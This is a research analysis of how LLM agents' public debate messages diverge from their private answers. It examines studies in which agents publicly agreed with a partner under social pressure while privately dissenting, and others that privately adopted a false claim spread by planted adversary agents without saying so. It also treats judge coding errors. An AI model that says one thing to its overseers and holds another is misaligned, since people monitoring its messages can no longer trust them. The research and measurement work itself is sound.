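Current models switched in about 5% of turns during a debate, while GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers without any debate. Differences between the two studies may help explain the gap. They used different models and questions, and the exam study kept only questions that had already produced disagreement. The prompt for GPT-4o encouraged change by telling it to "reconsider", while the prompt for Qian's agents discouraged it with the instruction "do not change it merely because you were asked to report it". Qian's agents could also see their own opening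 answer, with its reasons, throughout the debate.

Qian's study has no condition in which an agent reports its survey option again without seeing a new argument. Agents switched options in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, but some of those switches could be spontaneous, so the other agents may have caused even fewer.

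## Comparing public and private positions

Public–private divergence shows an effect of the audience only if nothing else differs between the two outputs.

### What has to match

A fair comparison keeps five things the same in both channels:

| Keep the same | A mismatch in the high-street debate |
|---|---|
| History | A writes its public message after reading all of B's messages, but the private prompt contains only a summary of them |
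| Question | A writes publicly about a trial closure, but the private question is about permanent closure |
| Categories | Only one channel has a code for hedged positions |
| Elicitation form | A writes a paragraph in public but picks from a list in private |
| Moment | A writes its public message before B offers compensation and answers privately afterwards |

Researchers can match public and private answers most closely by asking the same question twice and changing only the sentence about who will see the answer, as Bito and colleagues did with their ballots. However, the "public" answer is not the message that the other agents read, so researchers can use the paired answers to check the coded messages but not to replace them.

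Even a perfect match leaves random variation. Suppose an agent would choose "for" 70% of the time and "against" 30% of the time, whoever is listening. If the two answers are independent, they differ with probability

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

so the study would measure a divergence of 42% with no effect of the audience at all. A re-asking baseline shows how much of this variation there is. It also helps to count the two directions of divergence separately, because random variation should produce both about equally often and pressure to agree mostly one of them.

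### When disagreement has a price

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues nearly meet this standard because their two channels share the same public history and the same two decision labels. The agents choose the labels themselves, so a judge's errors can't affect the comparison.

The study covered ten models and three decisions: whether to promote a colleague, endorse a climate bill or submit a manuscript. In the baseline condition, the agents had only their roles. Two conditions gave the first agent a social reason to side with its partner, and two gave it a reason to stick to its role. The reason was either a past event, such as a sponsor's help with the agent's own promotion, or an expected one, such as an upcoming evaluation. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 750 runs (10 models × 3 decisions × 5 conditions × 5 repeats).

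The first agent's public and private labels differed in 2.8% of turns at baseline, 0.5% when the added text supported its role and 39.9% when agreement was socially advantageous. The partner, which was not the target of the pressure, never averaged more than 2.7%. This is some evidence that an off-the-record prompt does not create dissent by itself, because the same prompt produced very little at baseline. But pressure and confidentiality together may still lead the model to reproduce a familiar story in which someone agrees in a meeting and complains afterwards.

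The published standard error for the 39.9% is 1.3 percentage points, which is what 1,500 independent turns would give. But the turns come from only 300 runs, and the agents often kept the same pair of labels for several rounds. If every run had the same pattern in all five turns, the standard error would be about 2.8 points. The increase from the baseline is far too large for the bigger standard error to matter, but the figures for single models come from only 15 runs per condition.

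When the reason to agree lay in the past, divergence ranged from 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 92.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it lay in the future, the range was 0.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 90.7%. Flash-Lite's first agent agreed with its partner in 33.3% of turns both in public and off the record, compared with 12.0% and 10.7% at baseline. Because it moved in both channels, its 0.0% divergence resembles acceptance and doesn't show that the model resisted the pressure. A divergence rate should therefore be reported alongside the positions in each channel.

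The study's tables also contain enough information to recover the direction of divergence. If the first agent's two labels differ, exactly one of them matches the partner's. Let a be the share of turns in which the agent agrees only in public, and b the share in which it agrees only off the record. Then

a + b = divergence

a − b = public agreement − off-the-record agreement

Solving for a and b gives these numbers of turns, out of 75 per model, for the condition with a past reason to agree:

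| Model | Agreed only in public | Agreed only off the record | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 9 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 | 5 | 60.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 7 | 12 | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 6 | 20.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 7 | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 2 | 9.3% |

Across all ten models and both conditions with pressure to agree, about 89% of the divergent turns combined public agreement with private dissent. On average, this is the pattern compliance would produce. For the last four models in the table, however, the directions are so mixed that much of the divergence could be random variation. Five of DeepSeek's nine turns of public-only agreement come from a single run, the climate debate in which the agent endorsed the bill publicly and rejected it privately every time. With a future reason to agree, DeepSeek's pattern reversed,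 and it agreed with its partner only privately in 14 of 16 divergent turns.

The two labels also don't capture hedging. In the third turn of that climate debate, the agent's public label was "endorse", but the agent wrote that the endorsement memo "must explicitly condition our support" on a commitment to pursue enforcement. Under the high-street codebook, a coder who saw only the text would probably code this position as hedged. The agent's public and private positions would still diverge, but they would no longer be on opposite sides.

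### What the text and survey measures add

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues removed the labels and compared the remaining text in two ways. They first represented each text as a list of numbers and calculated cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Similarity fell from 0.730 at baseline to 0.660 under pressure to agree. The drop shows that the text changed as well as the labels, but similarity is a poor measure of whether two texts take the same position. At baseline, the labels almost always matched, yet similarity was only 0.730 because there are many ways to argue for the same conclusion. Two texts about the same weakness in a bill can also be very similar but reach opposite conclusions.

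The other comparison used natural language inference, in which a classifier estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Average contradiction rose from 2.1% to 19.4%, and implication fell from 32.7% to 15.3%. This method comes closer to measuring disagreement, but contradiction was only about half as common as divergent labels. In the climate debate, both channels named the bill's missing enforcement rules as a problem, and the classifier mostly rated the two texts neutral for the first few turns. The classifier can also overestimate contradiction. In one debate about a manuscript, both replies recommended a delay, one to protect a reputation for rigour and the other to avoid damaging it, but the classifier still assigned a substantial probability to contradiction.

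The survey asked for agreement with 15 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Public and private scores differed in 35.8% of pairs at baseline and 53.9% under pressure to agree, but fell on opposite sides of neutral in only 2.6% and 6.6%. Counting every difference in score as divergence would put DeepSeek's rate at about 63–66% in every condition, including the baseline. The study sensibly uses the baseline rate as a reference for calibration instead of assuming it is zero.

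Signed differences are more informative because random variation tends to cancel out. Under pressure to agree, private scores were lower than public ones on statements about the agent's agreement and confidence and about the merits of the proposal. They were higher on statements such as the claim that disagreeing with influential collaborators carries professional risks. This increase was the largest shift, but it averaged only 3.2% of the scale, or about 0.13 points, and much of it came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These answers aren't positions, but they help to interpret a divergence between public and private positions.

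The survey also led the researchers to discard about 15% of runs entirely and repeat them, because at least one answer in each was too malformed for the program to read. If malformed answers were more common in some kinds of debate, the remaining runs aren't a representative sample. If 15% of runs were lost in every condition, the 39.9% would fall to about 34% if none of the discarded turns diverged, and rise to about 49% if all of them did. The same calculation gives at most 17% for the baseline, so the main contrast would remain. The rates for individual open-weight models are less certain, because malformed answers came mainly from some of those models. The decision labels didn't depend on the survey, so the researchers could have kept them and recorded only the survey answers as missing.

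### When a false claim spreads

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the opposite pattern, in which agents adopted a claim privately but rarely endorsed it in public. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In each group, none, one or three were adversaries instructed to argue for the same false answer. The others had short personas, such as historian or engineer, and no instructions about the question. The study used six models and 143 questions, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model.

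After every round, each ordinary agent answered the question in a separate call that the other agents couldn't see. DeepSeek V4 Flash classified this private answer as true or false, and separately coded each public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false claim, or as unrelated to it. By the end, the share of ordinary agents who gave the false answer privately was 0.6% in groups without an adversary, 44.8% in groups with one and 60.5% in groups with three.

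The comparison of public messages with private answers covers "exposed" turns, meaning messages that ordinary agents wrote after at least one adversary had spoken. With three adversaries, the matching private answer was false in 51.6% of these turns, but the public message endorsed the false claim in only 19.7%.

One question was where Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer is Amsterdam, but the adversaries said Orchies. An agent called Grace privately answered "Orchies" both before and after the second round. In the chat between those answers, it said that many participants had come across Amsterdam, and it asked why the answers differed. The judge coded this message as hedged, although it would probably count as "no position" under the high-street codebook.

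Matching a message with a private answer is difficult in this design because the agents give private answers only between rounds. An agent that speaks fourth has read three new messages. Its private answer before the round cannot reflect those messages, and its answer after the round may also reflect six later speakers. Huang and colleagues use the later answer, so an agent that rejects the claim and is then persuaded by the next speaker would appear to have privately disagreed with its own message when it wrote it.

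They check this with two groups of turns in which no other agent speaks between the message and the private answer. The first speaker in a round writes its message with the same history it had for its private answer before the round. The last speaker's message can be paired with its private answer after the round, although the prompt for that answer also contains the message. The speaking order changed every round, so all the agents could contribute to both groups.

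| Turns | Private answer false | Message endorses the claim | Hedged or ignored, among privately false turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exposed turns | 51.6% | 19.7% | 57.8% |
| First speakers, earlier answer | 50.7% | 19.8% | 56.2% |
| Last speakers, later answer | 49.8% | 22.0% | 54.0% |
| False before and after the round | 100% | 36.2% | 57.6% |

The results are nearly the same each time, so the mismatch in timing explains very little of the gap. The first speakers provide the comparison least affected by this mismatch, and any study that collects private answers only between rounds could repeat it without collecting more data.

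### Asking for the agent's own view

The wording of the private question was another possible problem. It told agents to answer from their "knowledge and what was discussed", so an agent could have been summarising the chat. Huang and colleagues therefore put different questions to the same agents at the same points, using a sample of the saved conversations. The private answers had never entered the chat, which meant that they could rebuild each prompt without rerunning the discussion. For the final round with three adversaries, the results were:

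| Question | False answers | Originally false answers that stayed false |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 58.8% | – |
| The answer the agent itself believes | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| The same, with the agent's own messages anonymised | 53.9% | 86.4% |
| The answer the group settled on | 61.5% | 89.6% |

Asking for the agent's own belief lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points on average. The rate fell by 15 points for Gemma 4, from 69.8% to 54.8%, but hardly changed for Mistral Small 3.2. If the rate across all exposed turns fell in the same proportion as the average, it would drop from 51.6% to about 47%, still well above the 19.7% of messages that endorsed the claim.

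The anonymised version tests whether agents were merely staying consistent with their own public concessions, and anonymising made almost no difference. But public statements did predict later private answers. Among first speakers that held the true answer before the round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim gave the false answer privately afterwards, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. The endorsement came before the change, but it may have been an early sign of doubt rather than the cause of the change.

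To check the private codes, Huang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 recode 200 private answers. With the sample weighted to match the full data, the two judges agreed on 87.5% of the answers (kappa = 0.82). Applying the second judge's pattern of changes to all the answers lowered the final rate with three adversaries from 60.5% to 57.8%.

They report no such check for the public codes, although they acknowledge that chat messages are harder to code and that the judge may have missed implicit endorsements. The instructions make such misses more likely, because a private answer counted as false if it "states or implies" the false claim, while a public message had to support it "clearly". An agent that wrote "That fits with what Carol said" could have met the private standard but not the public one. The size of the gap depends on both the 51.6% and the 19.7%, but the second judge's results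 support only the 51.6%.

### Counting hedges and silence

The choice of categories matters even more. With three adversaries, the public messages of agents whose private answer was false received these codes:

| Public code | Share of privately false turns |
|---|---|
| Endorses the false claim | 34.3% |
| Ignores it | 36.6% |
| Hedges | 21.2% |
| Rejects it | 7.4% |
| Unrelated | 0.5% |

Of these turns, 34.3% clearly endorse the claim and 7.4% clearly reject it, so about 82% of the turns that take a clear side endorse it. When these agents took a clear side in public, it usually matched their private answer.

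The same table supports very different divergence rates:

| Rule for privately false turns | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Everything except endorsement diverges | 65.7% |
| Only hedging and ignoring count, as in the study's "hidden infection" | 57.8% |
| Ignoring and unrelated turns are left out, and hedging counts | 45.5% |
| Only endorsing and rejecting turns are compared | 17.7% |

The first rule fits a study of monitoring, because someone who reads the chat for endorsements will miss 65.7% of the privately false turns. The last rule is better for testing whether agents state the opposite of their private answer. But it leaves out more than half of the turns, and the agents that stayed vague might not have endorsed the claim as often as the agents that took a side, if forced to choose. The 7.4% of turns that rejected the claim also include some changes of mind. Rejections made up 19.3% of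 turns in which the agent adopted the false answer during the round and 5.8% of those in which it already had it.

Agents whose private answer was true provide a baseline for how often agents reveal a position in free conversation. They rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, endorsed it in 2.3%, and took no clear side in more than a third. An agent that asks a follow-up question or talks about something else isn't necessarily hiding anything.

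Huang and colleagues use the 61.9% figure to argue that the form of the chat can't explain the gap, since agents with false answers spoke up much less often. That seems right for part of the gap. Endorsements fall 27.6 percentage points short of 61.9%, compared with 65.7 points short if every agent is expected to state its answer in every turn. Some of the remaining difference could come from the judge, which may miss short signs of agreement. An agent that rejects a claim usually has to say so, but one that accepts a claim the adversaries keep repeating can just say "good point".

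Researchers should therefore publish the full table of private codes against public codes, including silence, and not just one divergence rate. Readers can then apply whichever rule fits their question.

### Coded messages and rating scales

*DEBATE* combines people's coded public messages with their private ratings. Its February 2026 version includes 2,832 people in 708 groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement on a six-point scale from "certainly disagree" to "certainly agree" and explained the rating in writing. In each of three rounds, they wrote a tweet-like post, read a partner's post, and chatted with that partner for four minutes. After the third round, they privately rated the statement again. GPT-4o-mini coded the public messages on the same scale.

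Private and public ratings aren't necessarily equivalent, even when they use the same numbers. Someone might select "certainly agree" privately and then post "I think the planets can influence your personality". A coder could reasonably read the post as "lean agree", two steps lower, even though the writer didn't mean to sound less certain. The scale also has no midpoint, so the coder has to rate a balanced post as either agreeing or disagreeing.

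The timing also differs, because the last post comes before the final conversation and the final rating comes after it. A person who changes their mind in that conversation would show a divergence even if they were open about it. The first post and the initial rating are a better match, because people write the post after giving the rating and before seeing anyone else's opinion. Any difference between these two can't be due to the discussion, so it reflects the audience, the change of form, coding errors and chance.

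The written explanations could help separate these. The same coder could label each person's private explanation and first post, so that both codes come from text. Comparing the explanation's code with the person's own rating would then show how much is lost when a coder infers a rating from what someone wrote. A debate study can do the same by asking an agent for a private choice and a one-sentence explanation.

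The coder's reported accuracy of about 90% measures how well GPT-4o-mini matches people who read the same messages, so it doesn't show whether the codes match the writers' own ratings. The figure may also be too high, because the researchers adjusted the prompt on 200 labelled messages and appear to have measured accuracy on the same kind of sample. Two human annotators agreed well on another 400 messages, with a kappa of 0.81 for stance.

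*DEBATE* avoids some of these problems by comparing changes within each channel. For every group, it calculates

change in spread = standard deviation at the end − standard deviation at the start

once for the posts and once for the private ratings. A negative value means that the members moved closer together. If the coder places every post one step too low, the spread stays the same. The measure can't detect divergence in individuals, however. If the two supporters and two opponents in a group swapped sides in private but not in public, the spread would remain constant in both channels.

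On seven statements with a factual or scientific answer, human groups hardly converged in public or in private. Groups of language models playing the same people, with the same initial ratings and first posts, converged much more in both. Convergence in private as well as in public looks more like acceptance than compliance, although the models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, are no longer current. The prompt for the models' final private rating may also have contributed to the convergence, because it began "Based on your previous discussions", which encourages an answer that reflects the conversation.

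### Why the findings point in opposite directions

The studies by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues and Huang and colleagues differ in almost every part of the design that could affect divergence:

| | Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A decision with no correct answer | A fact |
| Source of influence | A social cost of disagreeing with one partner | A false claim that up to three of ten agents repeat |
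| Basis for the agent's own position | A role description | The model's knowledge |
| Public position | One of two labels, chosen by the agent | One of five codes, assigned by a judge |
| Private prompt | A confidential, off-the-record reply | An answer from the agent's knowledge and the discussion |

The most important difference is probably the source of influence. A sponsor's goodwill gives an agent a reason to agree where the sponsor can see it, but isn't evidence that a candidate deserves promotion. Three participants confidently naming the same birthplace is some evidence, at least to an agent that isn't sure of the answer, and nobody punishes the agent for disagreeing. It makes sense that social pressure mainly affects the public reply, while a repeated factual claim also affects the private answer. Huang and colleagues draw a similar parallel with research on people, in which majorities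 mainly produce public agreement and minorities shift private judgements more than public behaviour.

The starting positions may strengthen this contrast. In the first study, the role description gives the agent a reason to prefer one side each time it replies, which helps keep its private position stable. The agents in the second study had no such reason, and knowing the correct answer beforehand wasn't enough to keep them from adopting a false one. On one of the three sets of questions, GPT-OSS-120B and Tencent's Hy3 both knew 85% of the answers before the discussion. With three adversaries, GPT-OSS ended with the false answer on 80% of the questions it had known, compared with 25% for Hy3.

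This explains why private answers moved in one study and not in the other, but not why so few agents voiced the false answer in public. The format is the more likely reason for that. Agents in the first study had to begin each public message by stating a side. Those in the second could ask a question instead, and in many turns they did that or something similar. If the agents in the second study had been required to state an answer, the gap between 51.6% and 19.7% might have been much smaller.

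The private prompts may have widened the difference between the two studies' results, since one prompt may encourage dissent and the other may encourage agreement with the discussion. Neither effect seems large enough to produce the main finding alone, given the low baseline in the first study and the own-view check in the second.

The two studies can't show how much the choice of models matters, because only GPT-OSS-120B took part in both. Its behaviour didn't follow one pattern across the two designs. In the first study, it was among the models whose public and private positions diverged least, and the direction of the divergence was mixed. In the second, it privately adopted the false answer more often than any other model.

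An experiment could separate the main explanations by varying the source of influence and the public format independently. In a high-street version, half of the debates would give agent A a reason to stay on good terms with the planner, and in the other half several agents would repeat the same false figure about lost parking spaces. In each half, A would have to begin its public message with a position in some debates and could write freely in others. The private question would be the same in every debate. If agents leave out their private position only when they can write freely, the format caused the gap in the second study.

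Another test would need no new debates. Researchers could return to the saved conversations from the second study and ask the agents the factual question again, this time telling them that the whole group will see the answer. These answers and the private ones would share the same history, question, categories, form and point in the conversation, and would differ only in audience.

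## How coding errors create false divergence

When a coder misreads one of two outputs that take the same position, the codes differ and the study counts a divergence that never happened. Even a fairly accurate coder produces many false divergences, because every comparison uses two codes and either can be wrong.

### Two categories, two chances of error

Suppose every output is either for or against closing the high street. Let a be the misclassification rate for public turns and b the rate for private records. Assume for now that the coder misreads both sides equally often, and that an error in one channel makes an error in the other neither more nor less likely. The probability that exactly one of the two codes is wrong is

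q = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

One error makes a true match look like a divergence and a true divergence look like a match. Two errors at the same point cancel out, because both codes switch sides. If d is the true divergence rate, the observed rate is

D = d(1 − q) + (1 − d)q

With 5% errors in each channel, q is 9.5%, which gives these results:

| True divergence | Observed divergence | Share of observed divergences that are real |
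|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 3% | 11.9% | 23% |
| 40% | 41.9% | 86% |

Coding errors inflate the divergence count most when divergence is rare, because there are more matches to misread. If 30 of 1,000 points truly diverge, the coder wrongly codes about 92 of the 970 matches as divergences and misses only about 3 of the real ones. If 400 points diverge, the coder adds 57 and misses 38, so the errors mostly cancel out in the total. At a true rate of 3%, real divergences outnumber false ones only if q is below 3%. That requires an error rate below about 1.5% in each channel, which few coders of free text achieve.

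Survey researchers have had the same problem with small groups. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, warn that very small measurement errors can lead to wrong conclusions about rare characteristics, such as being a non-citizen in a survey of American voters. Suppose a survey includes 20,000 citizens and 200 non-citizens, and 0.1% of the citizens tick the wrong box. That puts 20 citizens in the non-citizen group, and if most of them vote, it will look as if some non-citizens vote.

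With more than two categories, two errors don't always cancel out, because the coder may choose a different wrong code each time. If the true rate is zero and both error rates are 5%, observed divergence can reach 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, compared with 9.5% for two categories. The true rate d includes outputs that really differ by chance as well as any that differ because of the audience. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, for example, some answers changed when researchers simply asked again.

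### False changes over five turns

False changes within one channel arise in the same way. If an agent keeps the same position for five turns and the coder misreads each turn with a probability of 5%, the probability of at least one false change is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

The chance that all five codes are wrong in the same direction, which would show no change, is negligible. More than half of these agents have a single error in turn 2, 3 or 4, so they appear to leave their position and return to it one turn later. An error in turn 5 alone looks like a change of position in the last turn.

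Comparing the channels at every turn produces even more errors. An agent that never diverges is coded as diverging at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.095)⁵ ≈ 39.3%

A study that reports the share of agents that "ever diverged" could therefore get a result near 40% from errors alone.

### False transitions in panel surveys

Labour economists studied this problem decades ago in panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly. The US Current Population Survey, for example, records whether each person is employed, unemployed or out of the labour force. If an interviewer misclassifies someone one month but not the next, the data show a change in status that never happened.

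In *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, Poterba and Summers (1986) used a second interview, held about a week after the first, to estimate reporting errors. Both interviews asked about the same week, so any difference between the answers had to be an error. Of the people recorded as unemployed in the first interview, 16.1% were recorded as out of the labour force in the second. That is not much lower than the 20.9% of unemployed people who appeared to leave the labour force from one month to the next in the ordinary monthly data.

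After adjusting for the errors, Poterba and Summers estimated 5.20 million moves a month instead of the recorded 12.60 million, but the unemployment rate implied by the same figures hardly changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel out in a total, but each one can create a false move. Similarly, a coder could correctly report that half of the agents support closure in every turn and still miscode many of the changes. *Indian urban workers' labour market transitions* (2021) concludes that surveys of change need much higher accuracy than surveys of a single moment, because a small error can swamp the few real transitions.

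Abowd and Zellner (1985), in *Estimating Gross Labor-Force Flows*, adjusted data from the same survey a year before Poterba and Summers. Their corrections for false transitions were smaller, reducing the estimated movements by between 8% and 49%. The estimated size of the problem therefore depends on how researchers measure the errors, but both studies found that the survey recorded too many moves.

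Change in something that should be constant may be a sign of error. Poterba and Summers, in *Survey Response Variation in the Current Population Survey*, found that in a quarter of cases people changed their stated reason for being unemployed during a single spell of unemployment. They warn that such inconsistencies could badly distort studies of individual change.

The adjustment in the 1986 study assumes that an error in one month doesn't make an error in the next more likely. *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle* (2023) states a similar assumption for occupation codes, that given the true occupation, the code doesn't depend on the worker's history, demographic characteristics or the time. The equivalent assumption for a debate would be that the chance of a coding error doesn't depend on the agent's role, the turn or what anyone said before, which is unlikely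 to be strictly true.

Poterba and Summers tested how much the assumption mattered by supposing that half the people made errors at twice the average rate and the other half made none. This made someone who had just been misclassified 3.4 times as likely to be misclassified again as someone who hadn't. Even so, the most affected estimates moved only 16% of the way back towards the unadjusted data. When they assigned all the errors to a fifth of the people, the average adjustment shrank to 72% of its original size.

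For men aged 25 to 59, the method produced negative estimates of the number of moves between employment and being out of the labour force, which is impossible. Repeated errors may be part of the reason, but allowing for them in this way didn't remove the negative estimates.

### Errors that repeat

Repeated errors could be a bigger problem in debates because an agent often uses the same phrase in every turn. Suppose the judge misreads all five public turns of 5% of the agents and all five private records of 5%, independently, and makes no other errors. The average divergence per turn is still 9.5%, but its pattern is completely different. These are the shares of agents by number of falsely divergent turns:

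| Falsely divergent turns | Independent errors | Errors that repeat in every turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 90.5% |
| One | 31.9% | 0% |
| Two | 6.7% | 0% |
| Three or four | 0.7% | 0% |
| Five | Under 0.001% | 9.5% |

When the same coding error recurs, it creates no false changes within a channel, because all of the agent's codes there are wrong in the same way. But the false divergence between channels lasts the whole debate and looks like a settled difference between what the agent says in public and in private.

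Errors can also be correlated between the channels. If c is the share of points at which both codes are wrong, then

q = a + b − 2c

With independent errors of 5% in each channel, c is 0.25%. If the judge misreads the same 5% of points in both channels, perhaps because A writes "I can support moving forward" in both, c is 5% and q is zero. The study then finds no false divergence even though one position in twenty is coded wrongly, so a low rate of false divergence does not prove that the codes are accurate.

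The two sides may also have different error rates. Suppose the judge reads 10% of "against" texts as "for" but never makes the opposite error. If half of the texts are on each side, its overall error rate is 5%. But if every agent opposes closure in both channels, false divergence is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and if every agent supports closure in both, it is zero. A reader can't tell from the overall error rate which of these applies.

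A second judge may not reveal coding errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of judges in a group of ten. They estimate that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored these shared errors. Using a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

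### A false effect of social pressure

Errors distort results most when their rate differs between experimental conditions. Suppose all agents oppose closure in both channels and both conditions, so true divergence is always zero. Without social pressure, the judge misreads 3% of texts in each channel. Under pressure, agents hedge more in public, and the judge's error rate rises to 20% for public turns but stays at 3% for private ones. Differences in writing style can raise error rates in this way.

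| Condition | Public error | Private error | True divergence | Observed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 3% | 3% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Social pressure | 20% | 3% | 0% | 21.8% |

The study would report that pressure raised divergence by 16 percentage points, even though pressure changed how the agents wrote and not which side they took. With 1,000 independent points in each condition, a 95% interval would run from about 13 to 19 percentage points. Collecting more data would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

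The false divergence also looks like compliance. In the pressure condition, the codes show public support with private opposition at 19.4% of points and the reverse at 2.4%, so about 89% of the apparent divergence is in the direction the researchers expected.

A judge can create false divergence even if it treats the two conditions alike. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which concerns judges that score successive versions of an agent, distinguishes equal error rates on each kind of case from equal error rates overall. A judge can have the first without the second if one version produces more of the difficult cases. In the high-street example, the judge could misread 3% of plain texts and 37% of hedged ones in both conditions. If pressure raises the share of hedged public turns from zero to half, the overall error rate rises from 3% to 20%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*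 (2026) concludes that researchers can't generally apply a judge's error rates for one agent to another. The same caution applies to comparing conditions that change how agents write.

Equal error rates are less harmful because they shrink a real effect without reversing it. If true divergence is 3% without pressure and 40% with it, and q is 9.5% in both conditions, the observed difference is 30 points instead of 37. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper on testing changes to software products, shows how much a small inequality can matter. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones, and a change to the product raises the true success rate by 2 points, to 65%. The judge would report an improvement of 1.7 points. But if it recognised only 87% of the new version's good outputs, it would report a decline of 0.25 points.

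*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports a simulation in which the pattern of annotation errors mattered more than their number. The true effect of a treatment was 1.0, and an annotator with random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate overall, but each undercounted events in only one of the groups. Their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43, both further from the true effect, and the second exaggerated it.

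Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a distortion of this kind in real outputs. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, under prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with a model judge for unclear cases, marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. Crayton compared its marks with those of another language model, Mistral Large 3. For each condition, the scorer's net error is

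net error = α(1 − p) − βp

where p is the true share of answers with such a claim, α is the share of answers without one that the scorer wrongly marks, and β is the share of answers with one that it misses. The difference between two conditions' net errors is the amount by which the scorer distorts the comparison between them. In the high-street example, p is the true share of public turns that support closure, which is zero. The net error is therefore 3% without pressure and 20% with it, and public support seems to rise by 17 points.

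Crayton's scorer looked good overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). But α ranged from 2.6% (1 error in 38 answers) to 33.3% (7 in 21) across the six conditions. These figures are uncertain because the samples are small, and a statistical test could not rule out equal rates in all conditions (p = 0.11).

Crayton found stronger evidence in a second sample, comparing the scorer with the reference model on 300 matched cases per condition. In the scorer's coding, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral request to reconsider. The difference was only 2.3 points in the reference model's coding, with an interval that included zero, so the scorer had overstated it by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8).

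Other comparisons in the same study held up better. One effect shrank from 11.3 to 7.0 points but stayed positive, and another barely changed, from −16.3 to −16.7. A scorer that misleads in one comparison can therefore be adequate for another. The reference labels came from language models, not people, so the corrected figures could also be wrong.

### A judge that sees both channels

A judge that reads the public and private texts together can make the opposite mistake and miss a real divergence. If it has just coded A's public turn as "for", it may code an ambiguous private text as "for" too.

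The second interviews in the Current Population Survey offer some evidence of this from people. Interviewers could see the first answers for 80% of households, because they were supposed to reconcile any differences after asking the questions again, but not for the rest. Answers differed in about 3.0% of cases when the first answers were visible and 5.4% when they weren't. Poterba and Summers suspect that some interviewers used the first answers as a guide, which saved them the work of reconciling. Abowd and Zellner used only the interviews with visible first answers, which may partly explain their smaller adjustments.

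If a judge carried over its public code often enough to remove the same share of differences, an observed divergence of 41.9% would fall to about 23%. The effect may be quite different in size for model judges, because they have no workload to reduce. Carrying codes over at that rate would also cut false divergence in a condition without pressure from 9.5% to about 5.2%, so researchers could easily mistake the joint judge for the more accurate one. To check its accuracy, they need to test it on pairs that truly diverge, such as a planted public "for" and a planted private "against".

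### Signs of real divergence

The first check is a control condition without pressure. If error rates are the same in every condition and q is below 50%, observed divergence in the control can't be lower than q. On that assumption, the 2.8% control rate in the study by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues means that error can explain little of the 39.9% divergence under pressure. The second agent in those debates is another useful control, since its divergence was 0.3% without pressure on its partner and 0.6% with it. However, neither control can detect errors that arise only because pressure changes the first agent's writing. In the constructed example, the control rate was 5.8%, which is low enough to seem harmless.

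A same-channel repeat can detect some of those errors. Researchers ask the agent for a second public message and a second private record from the same history, keep both out of the debate, and code them. With error rates of 20% for public messages and 3% for private records, the codes for the two public messages would differ 32% of the time, and those for the two private records 5.8% of the time. The public messages would then differ from each other more often than from the private records (21.8%), a pattern that a settled difference between the channels wouldn't produce.

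The two repeat rates average 18.9% here. If errors are independent and there is no true divergence, the public–private rate exceeds this average by (a − b)², or 2.9 points. A clearly larger gap would point to real divergence.

However, repeats can miss errors that the judge makes consistently. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) distinguishes errors that stay with an item across conditions from errors that the judge makes afresh each time. If the judge misreads the same courteous phrase in both public messages, the codes will agree, wrongly suggesting that there is no problem.

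Direction helps most when the two error rates are similar, because false divergences then split about evenly between the two directions. When the rates differ, errors alone can produce a split of 89% to 11%, as the pressure example shows. Varying the side that the other agent, B, argues gives a better test. If B argues for closure in half of the debates and against it in the other half, an agent that accommodates B should move towards a different side in each half. A judge that reads courtesy as support for closure would instead push the codes towards "for" in both halves. This test isn't conclusive either, because a judge that often reads hedged messages as the opposite of what they say could still produce codes that look like accommodation.

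Divergence that persists over several turns is strong evidence against independent coding errors, which would produce five false divergences in a row for fewer than one agent in 100,000. In the study by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, divergence under pressure often approached 100% of runs over several consecutive turns, especially when the reason to agree lay in the future. A model judge that mislabeled the same phrase every time could also produce persistent divergence, but that can't explain this result because the agents chose their own labels.

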